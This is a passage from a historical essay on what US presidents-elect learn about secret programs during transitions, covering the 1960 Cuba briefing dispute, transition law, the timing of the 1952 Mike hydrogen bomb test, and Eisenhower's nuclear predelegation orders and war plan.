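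On 20 October, the day before the last debate, Kennedy's campaign called for strengthening the Cuban exiles who opposed Castro. Nixon assumed that Kennedy had learned of the secret plan from the CIA and was exploiting it. To protect the plan, Nixon attacked the proposal in the debate as dangerously irresponsible, although he privately supported something very similar. He publicly accused Kennedy of this in a 1962 book. The White House denied it, and Dulles, by then out of office, backed the denial. Realtime1960s' *Nixon Rejects Kennedy's Denial of 1960 Cuban Invasion Briefing* records Nixon's reply that Eisenhower had given instructions for Kennedy to be briefed on intelligence activities abroad as fully as Nixon was.

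Kennedy's aides disagreed about what he knew. Theodore Sorensen was certain that Kennedy knew nothing of the operation at the time of the debates. Richard Goodwin, who wrote the statement on Cuba, said CIA briefings had revealed the training of exiles for a possible invasion. Neither man had attended the briefings. Goodwin also said Kennedy was asleep when the campaign released the statement and had not approved it.

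Helgerson compared these recollections with the CIA's files in a chapter that the National Security Archive republished as *Into Politics With Kennedy and Johnson*. Dulles briefed Kennedy twice before the election, on 23 July and 19 September, and his notes list Cuba only as one of many trouble spots. But an internal memorandum of 15 November described new briefing material as "much more detailed and operational" than the July version, which suggests that the earlier briefing included at least some information about operations.

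The timing makes Nixon's full accusation hard to believe. In July the plan consisted almost entirely of propaganda and political work, with guerrilla teams of two or three men. Officials did not bring the idea of a conventional assault by exiles to the committee overseeing covert action until 3 November, and the committee rejected it. Kennedy may have heard a hint that the CIA was working against Castro, but Dulles is unlikely to have told him about an invasion.

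In later campaigns, the CIA waited until after the election to discuss covert action and its most sensitive sources. This avoids giving one candidate a secret to exploit, but nominees can still make public promises that conflict with an operation they don't know about.

### What the president-elect hears

Winning the election brings much wider access. The CIA's message to staff after the 2008 vote, *Promoting an Effective Transition*, said that Obama would see "the full range of capabilities" and that the agency would have two sets of consumers until noon on 20 January. The sitting president decides what to share. Before Dulles briefed Kennedy in Florida on 18 November 1960, Eisenhower's staff told Dulles to disclose only the operations that Eisenhower had approved case by case. White House records show approval for Cuba and some reconnaissance satellites, though Dulles's notes covered operations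 around the world.

The main document is the President's Daily Brief, a highly classified intelligence summary written for the sitting president. Recent presidents-elect have received the same edition as the incumbent. By the end of Obama's term, the brief came in three versions, and only he and ten others received the fullest one. The next version down left out the CIA's covert action programs and the Pentagon's compartmented programs, so a president-elect reading the president's copy may learn of some of them. But the brief mainly reports news from abroad, so its editors have little reason to mention a weapon that is making steady progress in an American laboratory.

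Covert action usually requires a separate briefing. Helgerson writes that senior intelligence officers have never agreed on when to give it. Some prefer to wait until a new administration has settled in. Others want the president-elect to know what exists in case a crisis on the first day involves one of the programs. His findings on the transitions up to 1992, republished as the National Security Archive's *Concluding Observations*, and his later chapters show how much practice has varied:

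| New president | Knowledge of the CIA's sensitive programs by inauguration |
|---|---|
| Eisenhower, 1953 | Limited |
| Kennedy, 1961 | Limited, but included the Cuba plan |
| Nixon, 1969 | Nothing up to date |
| Carter, 1977 | In-depth briefing |
| Reagan, 1981 | In-depth briefing |
| George H. W. Bush, 1989 | Thorough, after eight years as vice president |
| Clinton, 1993 | No briefing on covert action |
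| George W. Bush, 2001 | Overview of covert action and other operations on 11 January |
| Obama, 2009 | Overview of all covert action in early December |
| Trump, 2017 | No briefing on covert action |

Clinton missed this briefing because Robert Gates, the outgoing CIA director, chose to spend their only session on world events. On 7 December 2016, the CIA's deputy director briefed Vice President-elect Mike Pence and Michael Flynn, Trump's choice for national security advisor, on every covert program. According to Helgerson, Trump received no such briefing before taking office or in his first several weeks as president. He did attend 14 other intelligence briefings during the transition.

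An early briefing can lead to changes. Carter stopped some of the CIA's sensitive activities within weeks of taking office. A briefing can also lead officials to mistake silence for consent, when a president-elect who says nothing may only be observing the rule that there is one president at a time. Richard Bissell, who ran the Cuba operation and joined Dulles at the Florida meeting, recalled that they had avoided asking Kennedy for "a yea or nay". Kennedy asked questions but carefully gave no opinion. Bissell and Dulles still came away thinking that he was broadly favorable, and planning continued.

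### Obama without his aides, 6 November 2008

Two days after the 2008 election, McConnell and Michael Morell, head of the CIA's analysts, went to a federal building in Chicago to brief Obama. Woodward recounts that John Podesta and James Steinberg expected to join him. Podesta had been Clinton's chief of staff and Steinberg his deputy national security advisor, and both had had access to this sort of intelligence before.

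McConnell turned them away on George W. Bush's orders. Only the president-elect and people he had designated for top national security cabinet posts could hear how American intelligence achieved its successes, and Obama had not yet designated either man. Bush particularly wanted to protect human spies. He did not want "tourists" in the room, or "professors" who might later give something away in a speech or a book.

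Obama attended the briefing without his aides. McConnell told him about the spies who located drone targets in Pakistan, a new system for intercepting communications, and a secret CIA army of about 3,000 men in Afghanistan. He also described an ability to attack computer networks, which Bush had approved for use in Iraq in 2007. Obama then had nobody on his own side to discuss these secrets with. Podesta thought it was unhelpful to exclude the aides because Obama had little experience of intelligence briefings.

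Woodward reconstructed the conversation, and Obama would not confirm or deny specific quotations. But the exclusion itself is well supported, since Helgerson also mentions that McConnell lacked authority to admit some of Obama's key officials. Bush's fear of leaks had some basis. Woodward's book later described the briefing in great detail, including code names, as the Hoover Institution pointed out.

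The restriction lasted for only part of the transition. In early December the CIA gave its covert action overview to Obama, Joe Biden and about half a dozen future officials together, and the officials had more detailed sessions over the following weeks. In October 2016 Clapper tried to prevent a repeat by obtaining written White House approval for a list of positions whose future holders could read the President's Daily Brief, and for rules on who could attend briefings with the president-elect. Earlier administrations had relied on custom and informal permission.

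A list of positions helps only when the president-elect has chosen people for them. During Obama's transition, intelligence experts briefed more than 50 incoming officials. They briefed far fewer during Trump's 2016 transition because he had chosen relatively few people below cabinet level by Inauguration Day.

### The written handover of 2008–09

The Bush administration's National Security Council staff also wrote 40 memoranda for their successors, explaining what the administration had found in 2001, what it had tried and what remained to be done. Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security advisor, and three colleagues published 30 of them in 2023, after declassification.

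One example is *Intelligence Reform and New Ways to Do Intelligence* (Slick, 2008), a memorandum dated 10 November, six days after the election. Steve Slick, who wrote it, was responsible for intelligence programs and reform at the council. The memorandum's attachments include a chronology of the administration's intelligence reforms. An incoming official could use papers like these to check dates and earlier decisions without finding the person who remembered them, which Truman could not do in 1945.

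Individual agencies wrote their own briefings. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, prepared a 289-page transition book for Obama's team. Its briefing for the incoming Bush administration eight years earlier was 42 pages long.

Written handovers still depend on outgoing officials, who choose the subjects and have reason to present their own record well. New advisers also still need access to compartmented programs. If outgoing officials describe such a program in a separate annex, a new adviser may read the main memorandum without learning that the annex exists.

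### What the law requires

The Presidential Transition Act of 1963, which took effect in 1964, began as a law about offices and money. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transition Act* (2024) explains that it authorizes the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's property and purchasing agency, to provide a president-elect with office space, staff pay and other services. Congress has since amended it several times:

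- **2000:** GSA gained authority to run orientation sessions for future appointees.
- **2004:** Congress required a classified summary for the president-elect and faster security clearances.
- **2010:** Nominees became eligible for government support before the election.
- **2015 bill, signed in 2016:** Congress required the sitting administration to set up transition councils and begin planning months ahead.
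- **2019 bill, signed in 2020:** Congress tightened the timetable for agreements between nominees and the government, and required each transition team to have an ethics plan.
- **2022:** Congress changed the rules for an election in which the losing side has not conceded.

The 2004 amendment matters most for secret programs. It followed a recommendation by the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. Under Congress' *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* (2004), outgoing officials must give the president-elect a "detailed classified, compartmented summary" as soon as possible after the election. It must cover:

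- "specific operational threats to national security"
- "major military or covert operations"
- "pending decisions on possible uses of military force"

The Center for Presidential Transition's *Presidential Transition Act Post Election Requirements* (2020), a guide from a nonpartisan group that advises transition teams, shortens the middle category to "covert military operations". The statute is broader and covers major military operations whether or not they are secret, and covert operations whether or not the military runs them. A reader of the guide might therefore leave a CIA sabotage campaign out of the summary, though the statute clearly covers it.

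The amendment also addresses the shortage of cleared advisers. PolicyRisk's *Security Clearances for Transition Team Members* (2026) reproduces the rule as it stood in April 2026. A nominee can request clearances for transition staff before the election, and agencies must finish the checks, as far as possible, by the day after it. The Center for Presidential Transition (2024) notes that investigators should vet people chosen for senior national security jobs, down to undersecretary, quickly enough for them to be cleared before inauguration.

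### Would the summary include a secret weapons program?

A secret research and development program can fall outside all three categories. An "operational threat" ordinarily means something an enemy is preparing to do, so an American program is not one. Officials describing a rival's weapon might mention the American equivalent, but the wording does not require them to. Designing a weapon in an American laboratory is also neither a military operation nor covert action in the legal sense.

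The closest category, pending decisions on force, would probably include a new weapon if commanders were asking permission to use it. But by then the government may have spent most of the money, settled the design and trained the people who will deliver the weapon. A program still several years from use would raise no such decision, even if the new president would soon have to make the most important choices about it.

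If the law had existed in November 1944 and Thomas Dewey, the Republican candidate, had beaten Roosevelt, Roosevelt's officials could have argued that the Manhattan Project did not belong in Dewey's summary, because no atomic bomb yet existed and nobody was asking the president for permission to drop one. A more scrupulous official might have included it, since the Army already intended to use the bomb in the war. By April 1945 the argument for including it would have been much stronger, but the law would not have helped Truman, because the duty to prepare a summary arises only after a general election.

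The summary is more likely to cover operations than weapons programs. It should include a CIA mission to raise a Soviet submarine or sabotage a foreign factory, as long as officials consider it "major". The law probably treats the two differently because the commission behind it was worried about a new administration facing a sudden attack and had no particular reason to think about weapons in development.

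Outgoing officials are free to tell a president-elect more than the law requires. But the amendment sets no deadline in days and does not require anyone to certify that the summary is complete. It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether a president-elect has received one. Helgerson's chapter on 2016 discusses Trump's oral briefings at length but never mentions the summary.

### The delayed transitions of 2000, 2020 and 2024

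On three occasions since 2000, the winner has lost several weeks of the transition:

| Election | Cause of the delay | Days from election to key step |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2000 | Disputed count in Florida | 28 to George W. Bush's first daily intelligence briefing; 37 to GSA support |
| 3 November 2020 | GSA did not recognize Biden as the apparent winner | 20 to GSA support; 27 to his first President's Daily Brief |
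| 5 November 2024 | Trump's team had not signed the required agreements | 21 to an agreement with the White House; 28 to one on background checks |

At the end of November 2000, Clinton approved briefings for Bush while the election result was still in dispute. They began on 5 December, a week before the Supreme Court ended the recount. Al Gore, Bush's opponent, was already receiving the President's Daily Brief as vice president. GSA released office space and money for the transition only after Gore conceded. The 11 September commission later found that the dispute had cut the normal transition in half and slowed the appointment of senior officials. Congress responded with the summary and clearance rules of 2004.

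The delay in 2020 resulted from a discretionary decision. The law at that time required the head of GSA to identify the apparent winner before support could begin, but set no standard for doing so. Emily Murphy, whom Trump had appointed to the post, waited until 23 November while Trump challenged the results. Her letter released funds and gave Biden's team access to the agencies, and Biden received his first President's Daily Brief a week later.

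In mid-December, after formal recognition, the Pentagon suspended its meetings with Biden's staff. Christopher Miller, the acting secretary of defense, said both sides had agreed to a holiday break, but Biden's team denied agreeing to one. Recognition had given the team a right to request meetings but no practical way to make officials attend.

Congress dealt with the recognition problem in the Presidential Transition Improvement Act of December 2022. If more than one candidate has not conceded five days after the election, GSA must support each of them until the outcome is clear. This rule would have given Biden GSA support about two weeks sooner. The act does not require a sitting president to share the President's Daily Brief, so sharing it remains a matter of custom.

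In 2024 the new rule did not come into play because Kamala Harris conceded the day after the election. The delay came instead from Trump's team, which did not sign its agreement with the White House, due by 1 October, until 26 November, after a dispute partly over ethics requirements. Until then, his advisers could not begin formal work inside the agencies. A separate agreement on 3 December allowed the FBI to start background checks. The team never signed an agreement with GSA, whose support comes with limits on private donations and a duty to disclose donors. Trump funded the transition privately instead.

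The 2022 amendment contains no remedy for a president-elect who declines help. On 20 January 2025, Trump dealt with part of the resulting backlog by signing a memorandum that ordered interim Top Secret clearances, with eligibility for compartmented intelligence, for White House staff on a list from his counsel. The clearances lasted up to six months and did not require a finished background check. A new president can copy this method once in office, but a president-elect has no authority to use it.

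## What outgoing presidents settled in advance: the 1952 hydrogen bomb test and Eisenhower's nuclear orders

In the last months of a term, a president can still make decisions that limit the next one. Truman left Dwight Eisenhower the result of a 1952 hydrogen bomb test, and nobody can undo what a test reveals. Eisenhower later left John F. Kennedy a set of orders for nuclear war. Orders to military commanders are easier to cancel, but they stay in force after the president who approved them has left office. To replace them, the new president has to learn of them, understand them and have an alternative.

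### What the Mike test was for

Truman gave the hydrogen bomb top priority on 31 January 1950, five months after the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb. An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb also fuses light atoms, which takes so much heat that only an atomic bomb can start it. Designers could make the explosion almost as large as they liked by adding fusion fuel. The physicist Edward Teller's early design failed in calculations, but in 1951 he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better one, in which radiation from an atomic bomb crushes and ignites a separate container of fusion fuel.

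"Mike" was the first full-scale test of that idea. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Approval for Operation Ivy* proposed two explosions at Enewetak, a Pacific atoll, in the fall of 1952. Mike would produce a large thermonuclear (fusion) reaction, "if possible", so that scientists could study it. The other shot would test a very powerful atomic bomb that the military wanted. The Mike device stood 20 feet high, weighed 82 tons and needed refrigeration equipment to keep its hydrogen fuel liquid, so it was not a usable weapon. According to Wellerstein (2012) in *The Ivy MIKE leak*, its designer meant it to prove that the idea worked, not to be carried by an airplane.

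Specialists who met at Los Alamos in June to plan the atoll's evacuation expected the explosion to equal 4 to 5 million tons (megatons) of TNT. Their *Report of Evacuation Plans Conference* (1952) gave 10 megatons as the reasonably possible maximum. Mike produced 10.4 megatons, nearly 700 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. It destroyed the island of Elugelab and left an underwater crater about 1,500 yards across. The crater was deep enough to hold the Empire State Building, according to the Energy Department's page on the film *Operation Ivy, Parts 1 and 2*.

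The explosion took place on 1 November at Enewetak, which was still 31 October in Washington. Americans voted on 4 November.

### The disarmament panel's case for waiting

In the spring of 1952, Secretary of State Dean Acheson appointed a panel of consultants to look for new approaches to disarmament. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list five of them: J. Robert Oppenheimer; Vannevar Bush; Allen Dulles of the CIA; Joseph Johnson, head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and John Dickey, president of Dartmouth College. Their secretary was McGeorge Bundy, a Harvard professor who became Kennedy's national security advisor in 1961.

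The panel wrote a memorandum on the timing of the test, which the State Department later published in *Policy of the United States With Respect to Atomic Energy*. The panel wanted the government to postpone Mike until the next president could consider the question. Whoever won the election would have to deal with the consequences within three months.

They also thought that exploding Mike would end a chance for an agreement with Moscow. Neither country had tested a hydrogen bomb, and the two governments might agree not to. Earlier disarmament plans had failed partly because the Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors. A ban on hydrogen bomb tests would not need inspectors, because each side could detect such a large explosion from far away. After a successful American test, Soviet leaders would have little reason to accept a ban that left them behind. They would also know that a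 hydrogen bomb was possible, and their scientists might find clues to the design in the fallout.

The panel thought the United States could safely delay the hydrogen bomb test because it already had a large and growing stock of atomic bombs. An atomic bomb due to be tested in the same series later produced about half a megaton, enough to destroy almost any city.

Bush took the argument to Acheson in person. He explained why in April 1954, at the hearing that ended with Oppenheimer losing his security clearance. Bush testified that it was "utterly improper" to hold the test just before an election and leave the new president responsible for an accomplished fact. He still thought the United States had made a grave error by not trying for a test ban first.

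A note at the Truman Library (1952) records that Dulles called on Acheson on 2 September to arrange a meeting with Oppenheimer and Dickey. They wanted to ask whether the panel should write a report at all or suspend its work for the time being. They feared that newspaper columnists would get hold of a report.

### Other reasons to move the date

Hans Bethe, a physicist who had first refused to work on the hydrogen bomb and later helped design it, asked for a much shorter delay. Wellerstein (2012), in *Bethe argues against the MIKE test (1952)*, reproduces his letter of 9 September to Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Bethe no longer argued that the country should do without the weapon, but he worried that members of Congress or columnists would use a successful test in the campaign and convince voters that the United States was invincible and could risk a major war. Officials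 would struggle to correct that impression because their best arguments were classified. He also expected careless boasting to frighten people in Western Europe and push their governments toward neutrality.

Bethe asked Dean to postpone the test until at least 5 November, and preferably 15 November. He said a delay of two weeks or a month would have an "almost unnoticeable" effect on the Los Alamos program. He also wanted the government to tell both candidates about the test beforehand, and suggested Oppenheimer as the messenger.

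In *Oral History Interview* (Hess, 1971), Eugene Zuckert, one of the atomic energy commissioners, recalled a narrower concern, that somebody would accuse Truman of playing politics with a weapon if news of the test leaked just before the vote. Zuckert told Dean, who went to see the president.

The proposals are easy to confuse because they all involved the election, but only the panel's would have passed the decision to Truman's successor:

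| Who wanted to wait | Until when | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Zuckert, with Truman's support | After the vote on 4 November | Avoid a charge of electioneering |
| Bethe | 5 November at the earliest, ideally 15 November | Keep the bomb out of the campaign and avoid alarming allies |
| Disarmament panel | After the new president could consider it | Leave the decision to the successor and try for a test ban |

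### The case against delay

Truman approved the test series on 10 September, the day after Bethe wrote. Many officials were unwilling to reopen the decision. Stalin's government had rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy, American troops were fighting in Korea, and the Soviet Union had built an atomic bomb sooner than most American experts expected. If Soviet scientists were already working on a hydrogen bomb, an American pause might only help them catch up. They were working on one, though American officials did not know how far they had got.

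Postponement could also look political. If it came out that Truman had held back the country's most powerful weapon on the advice of scientists who had opposed it, his critics in Congress would have had a better campaign issue than the test itself. Opponents of delay could add that voters had elected Truman for a full term, and that if presidents put off every serious decision in their last months, no one would make those decisions for part of every fourth year.

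In a State Department memorandum printed just before Lay (1952), in *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons*, some diplomats told Acheson that they had not seen "any necessary connection between the elections" and the panel's work. They thought the United States had gained the initiative over Moscow in the United Nations disarmament talks, and they wanted careful study before any step that might affect it.

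According to Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin's biography of Oppenheimer, Secretary of Defense Robert Lovett told colleagues in October to drop the idea of postponement and destroy any papers on it. He seems to have done so partly because such a paper could have ruined the people who signed it in the anti-communist investigations of the time. If officials had followed his advice, Eisenhower's advisers would have found no record of the proposal.

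### Why the test went ahead

Truman wanted to move the date of the test. Zuckert recalled that Dean returned from the White House, said the president agreed, and told him, "You go out there and see if you can get that shot stopped." Zuckert flew to Enewetak, spent several days there and was eventually given responsibility for the decision. The day before the shot, he decided to let it proceed because of the weather forecast. The wind would carry the fallout, and if the crew passed up a suitable day, they could not know when the next would come.

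Wellerstein puts the emphasis elsewhere, writing that officials judged a delay to be politically tricky. The two explanations are compatible. Truman could have ordered a postponement from Washington, but he would have had to explain the order if it leaked. Sending a commissioner to look for a practical reason to wait was safer for him. Zuckert did not find one, so a single commissioner at a test site made the final decision on the date while looking at a weather forecast. Zuckert's account comes from an interview nearly twenty years later, but it is first-hand and he had no obvious reason to invent the trip.

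Even then, Truman only wanted to wait until after election day. Nothing in Zuckert's account suggests that Truman wanted to leave the decision to his successor.

The commission made one more change at the last minute without waiting for Truman. On 30 October, Dean informed the National Security Council staff that the device would contain more enriched uranium and less plutonium than the president had approved. Snapp (1952) circulated the correspondence in *Approval for IVY*. Dean reasoned that the new amounts fell within the president's authorization because the two changes roughly balanced in cost and in value for making weapons. That same day, the commission cabled the task force to proceed, and the council's executive secretary noted that Truman was being informed. The change was small, but it shows that the people running a program can decide for themselves how far a president's approval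 extends.

Within hours of the test, a reporter from *Time* telephoned the commission to ask whether the hydrogen bomb had gone off, and *Life* was asking the Pentagon the same question, although Zuckert remembered that there was no leak. The first newspaper story appeared on 7 November. Wellerstein thinks the press deliberately held back. If so, their restraint helped Truman avoid an election dispute.

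### How Eisenhower found out

Truman asked Dean to tell Eisenhower at once. Dean wrote a top secret letter on 7 November, three days after the election, and sent it to Georgia with Roy Snapp, the commission's secretary. In *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, Hewlett and Holl reconstruct Snapp's meeting with Eisenhower largely from Snapp's notes.

Snapp arrived at the Augusta National Golf Club on the morning of 11 November, carrying a pistol to protect the letter. He and Eisenhower met in the manager's small office, with the doors open and golfers joking outside. Before Snapp could open the envelope, Eisenhower asked whether private companies could build reactors that produced both electricity and plutonium. Snapp had not prepared for this and answered as best he could.

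Eisenhower then read that the United States had exploded "the first full-scale thermonuclear device" and that the island was missing. He stopped from time to time to ask about technical terms. When Snapp said that a deliverable weapon was at least a year away, Eisenhower asked why. Snapp explained that Mike had been an experiment and the device was far too large for a bomber.

Eisenhower did not question the decision to hold the 1952 hydrogen bomb test, but he was uneasy about what it meant. He supported research and understood why scientists wanted more powerful weapons, but saw no need "to build enough destructive power to destroy everything". He also worried that nuclear weapons were becoming so cheap that some junior officer might decide to use them like any other weapon.

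Eisenhower pressed hardest for secrecy. The commission planned to say only that the tests had included "experiments contributing to thermonuclear weapons research". Eisenhower objected to telling the Russians anything, and accepted this wording only when Snapp assured him that the commission had used the same words after its tests in 1951.

Dean had also prepared a long report on the nuclear stockpile, the commission's organization and its current problems. Eisenhower was interested but had nowhere to store a classified document, so he asked the commissioners to brief him in person. He chose New York because it would be "very awkward" to be seen in Washington before the inauguration. Snapp burned Dean's letter after the meeting.

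The commissioners met Eisenhower on 19 November at the Commodore Hotel. Their staff had made large cards for him, since he was known to like short, graphic presentations. One card compared the explosive power of the stockpile in 1945 and 1952 with projections for 1956 and 1966. The card on weapon types gave only Mike's dimensions and weight, because the commission considered the test its most sensitive secret. The chart of factories and laboratories left out Livermore, the new weapons laboratory in California.

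Eisenhower therefore learned far more about the country's nuclear weapons before taking office than Truman had. He had led armies and knew how to question a military program. But his briefings came from the commission that had built the Mike device, and it told him about the test after it had happened. Hewlett and Holl's account of the Augusta meeting does not mention that anyone had proposed leaving the decision whether to test to him.

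### Would a delay have left Eisenhower a real choice?

A delay of one or two weeks would have kept the Mike test out of the campaign and changed little else. Truman would have had to wait at least 81 days, until the inauguration, to give Eisenhower the decision, and probably until spring to give new officials time to study the question.

The weapons program could probably have accommodated that delay. Before the test, officials expected about 18 months between a successful experiment and the first hydrogen bombs in the stockpile. The Atomic Energy Commission's *The Thermonuclear Weapon Test Program* (1952), a staff paper for a meeting on 22 December, considered when to hold the next test series, Operation Castle. The commission's planners were willing to postpone Castle until spring 1954 so that designers could use results from earlier tests in Nevada. If they could wait for better data,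 they could also have waited some months for a new president, although a late Mike test might have delayed Castle too.

With hindsight, the military risk looks small. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with some fusion fuel in August 1953, but its yield was about 400,000 tons of TNT, less than that of the largest American atomic bomb. It did not test a true two-stage hydrogen bomb until November 1955. If Castle had slipped by six months, the United States would still have tested its deliverable designs more than a year before that. Wellerstein thinks the country could have skipped Truman's crash program altogether and still come out ahead. But nobody in Washington could be sure of this in 1952, and the Soviet atomic bomb had surprised officials in 1949, so they had good reason to expect another surprise.

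Eisenhower seems less likely to have used the time to seek a ban. He distrusted Moscow enough to object to a one-sentence press release. The day after his inauguration, the acting chairman of Congress's atomic energy committee told him of a long staff study accusing the commission of having been too slow on the hydrogen bomb. If he had then postponed the test further, many of his fellow Republicans would have opposed him. However, Stalin died on 5 March 1953, and his successors wanted to reduce tensions. Moscow might have been more receptive to an offer to ban hydrogen bomb tests in April than in the previous October, but there is little evidence that Stalin's successors would have given up a weapon they were so close to testing.

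Delaying the test would therefore have left the choice to Eisenhower, who would probably have gone ahead. The delay might still have been worthwhile, because its drawbacks were modest, its possible benefit was enormous, and even a decision to proceed would have obliged his administration to consider a ban before the first test. Mike did not commit Eisenhower to producing hydrogen bombs in quantity, and he made those decisions himself. But he could no longer offer Moscow an agreement under which neither country would ever find out whether the weapon worked.

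### Eisenhower's instructions to commanders

By the late 1950s Eisenhower faced a different problem from the reckless junior officer he had mentioned to Snapp. A Soviet missile could reach Washington in about half an hour. If it killed the president or cut communications, American forces might be destroyed while their commanders waited for an order that nobody could send.

Eisenhower gave commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in an emergency, a policy called predelegation that Johnson inherited in 1963. Eisenhower began with air defense in 1956, so that pilots and missile crews could use nuclear warheads against incoming bombers. In May 1957 he approved a broader authorization. Officials took more than two years to turn it into detailed instructions, and letters went out to a small group of senior commanders in December 1959.

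Under the instructions, a commander could use nuclear weapons only if there was clearly no time to get a decision from the president or someone legally entitled to act in the president's place. The weapons could be used to defend the United States, to retaliate for a nuclear attack on it, or to protect major American forces under attack abroad. The commander also had to guard against acting on an accident or false information. These were serious restrictions, but the commander still had to judge whether an attack was large enough and whether the president was really out of reach.

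Records of Eisenhower's meetings in 1958 show that he was reluctant to put the policy in writing and worried that someone down the chain of command might do something foolish. The government kept the instructions secret for decades. The National Security Archive published the first documents confirming them in 1998.

Such an authorization helps deter an enemy who might hope to win by killing the president. It also covers the moment of succession, when a new president may not yet know the procedures. But it gives unelected officers the most important decision a president can make, and it automatically stays in force under successors who had no part in writing it. Canceling it would bring back the weakness it was meant to fix, so a new president needs an alternative before changing it.

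### The first integrated war plan

Eisenhower also left a plan for what American forces would do after an order to attack. During the 1950s the Air Force and Navy had drawn up their plans separately. They assigned several bombs to some targets without telling each other, and one service's bombers might have flown into the other's explosions.

In August 1960 Eisenhower approved a joint planning staff in Omaha, under the head of the Air Force's Strategic Air Command, to combine these plans. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that Eisenhower did so partly because he did not want to leave his successor the "monstrosity" of uncoordinated forces. The staff produced the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, or SIOP-62. The Joint Chiefs of Staff approved it on 2 December 1960, less than a month after Kennedy won the election, and Eisenhower then accepted it. It took effect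 in April 1961, when Kennedy was president.

The plan combined the forces but gave the president few choices about how to use them. With enough warning, the United States would launch more than 3,000 nuclear weapons at about 1,000 aiming points in the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe. The plan's options depended mainly on how many bombers and missiles had time to get ready. None let a president spare China in a war with the Soviet Union, or strike military bases without also striking cities. The planners estimated that the attack would kill hundreds of millions of people.

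Eisenhower knew something was wrong with the nuclear war plan. In November he sent his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, to Omaha, who returned with evidence of enormous overkill. Eisenhower told an aide that the presentation frightened the devil out of him. At a briefing in December, General David Shoup, commandant of the Marine Corps, objected to killing vast numbers of Chinese people in a war that might not involve China.

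Eisenhower still approved the plan, for sensible reasons. The planners had fixed the worst problems of coordination, and the older plans would have been just as destructive and more chaotic. If he had left the decision to Kennedy, Kennedy would have started with those older plans. But Eisenhower could have approved the new plan for a limited period and sent Kennedy a frank account of Kistiakowsky's criticisms, which would have taken little effort and helped Kennedy see where to begin.

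### What Kennedy's staff found in January 1961

Eisenhower met Kennedy on 19 January 1961 and went over the emergency procedures for nuclear war with him. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, later wrote that Kennedy's staff learned of the predelegation partly from him. Ellsberg had studied nuclear command in the Pacific, where officers told him that Admiral Harry Felt, the regional commander, had a letter from Eisenhower giving him advance authority to use nuclear weapons, and that Felt had passed similar authority to commanders below him. Ellsberg recalled telling Bundy that January and finding him surprised. He wrote this decades later and was describing his own importance, so the details deserve some caution.

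On 30 January, ten days into the new administration, Bundy warned Kennedy in writing that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Russian military action "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if he could not reach the president. Communications could fail at either end, he added. Bundy wanted an urgent review of the military policies they had inherited, along with thousands of nuclear weapons, from Eisenhower. Nine years earlier, he had helped Oppenheimer's panel argue that a new president should have a say on the hydrogen bomb.

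Kennedy left the predelegation in force. By Ellsberg's account, a White House aide explained that Kennedy, a former Navy lieutenant, was in no position to reverse a decision by Eisenhower, a five-star general. Kennedy also had no better way to ensure a response if an attack killed him. His administration improved command posts and communications, so commanders were less likely to lose touch with the president and have to use the authority.

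The war plan changed faster, but not in time for the first crisis. Robert McNamara, the new secretary of defense, went to Omaha in early February and soon ordered a revision. In July, as a confrontation over Berlin developed, Bundy warned Kennedy that the current plan was "dangerously rigid" and might leave him very little choice. Kennedy did not receive a formal briefing on it until 13 September. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, explained that the planners had designed it to be used as a whole, and that holding back parts of it would be difficult and risky. Kennedy depended on this plan, which both he and Eisenhower had found alarming, for his first eighteen months in office. Its replacement, SIOP-63, took effect in August 1962, with options to withhold attacks on China or on cities.

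The Cuban missile crisis showed how hard it can be to know what standing instructions mean in practice. On 22 October 1962, Kennedy wanted to be certain that American missile crews in Turkey and Italy would not fire without his direct approval, even if Soviet forces attacked them. Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, replied that existing orders covered this and that the Joint Chiefs did not want to send another. Kennedy insisted on a new message. Like Truman's order to stop the atomic bombing in August 1945, it was specific and left no doubt about who would decide. Kennedy could give it because he had time and working communications, whereas predelegation was meant for situations in which a president might have neither.

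### Johnson keeps the order, then narrows it

Johnson approved an updated version of the instructions in March 1964. This was awkward in an election year because his opponent, Barry Goldwater, had proposed letting the American commander of NATO forces use small nuclear weapons without asking the president, and Johnson's campaign presented Goldwater as reckless. In September, Johnson assured an audience in Seattle that nuclear weapons would be released only by presidential decision.

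The statement was defensible in a narrow sense, because the standing authority was a presidential decision made in advance. But voters who heard it would not have guessed that officers could already act without a new order. Because the policy was kept secret from enemies, the two candidates argued about delegation without telling the public that it already existed.

Johnson made a more substantial change in October 1968, three weeks before the election and after he had announced that he would not run again. His advisers pointed out that, if the president died or disappeared during an attack, the instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional or accidental. Johnson agreed to allow a limited response to a small or accidental nuclear attack, and to rule out a nuclear response to a conventional one.

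That decision also came in a president's last months, but it left Richard Nixon with more choices, because he could restore the broader authority. If a war had started during the transition, the new rules would have reduced the chance that a commander destroyed China over a Soviet mistake.

### Coded locks

Written rules do not physically stop anyone from using a weapon. In late 1960, members of Congress's atomic energy committee toured bases in Europe where allied crews kept aircraft armed with American nuclear bombs. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos scientist who went with them, later described seeing these planes on a runway guarded by a single young American soldier, who had a rifle and little idea what to do if the pilots tried to take off.

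Agnew helped promote a technical solution, the permissive action link, which is a coded lock inside the weapon or its launching equipment. It interrupts arming, so a crew with full possession of the bomb cannot produce a nuclear explosion until someone enters the correct code. Early versions were simple combination locks. Later ones have an electronic controller deep inside the weapon, and repeated wrong guesses can disable the weapon.

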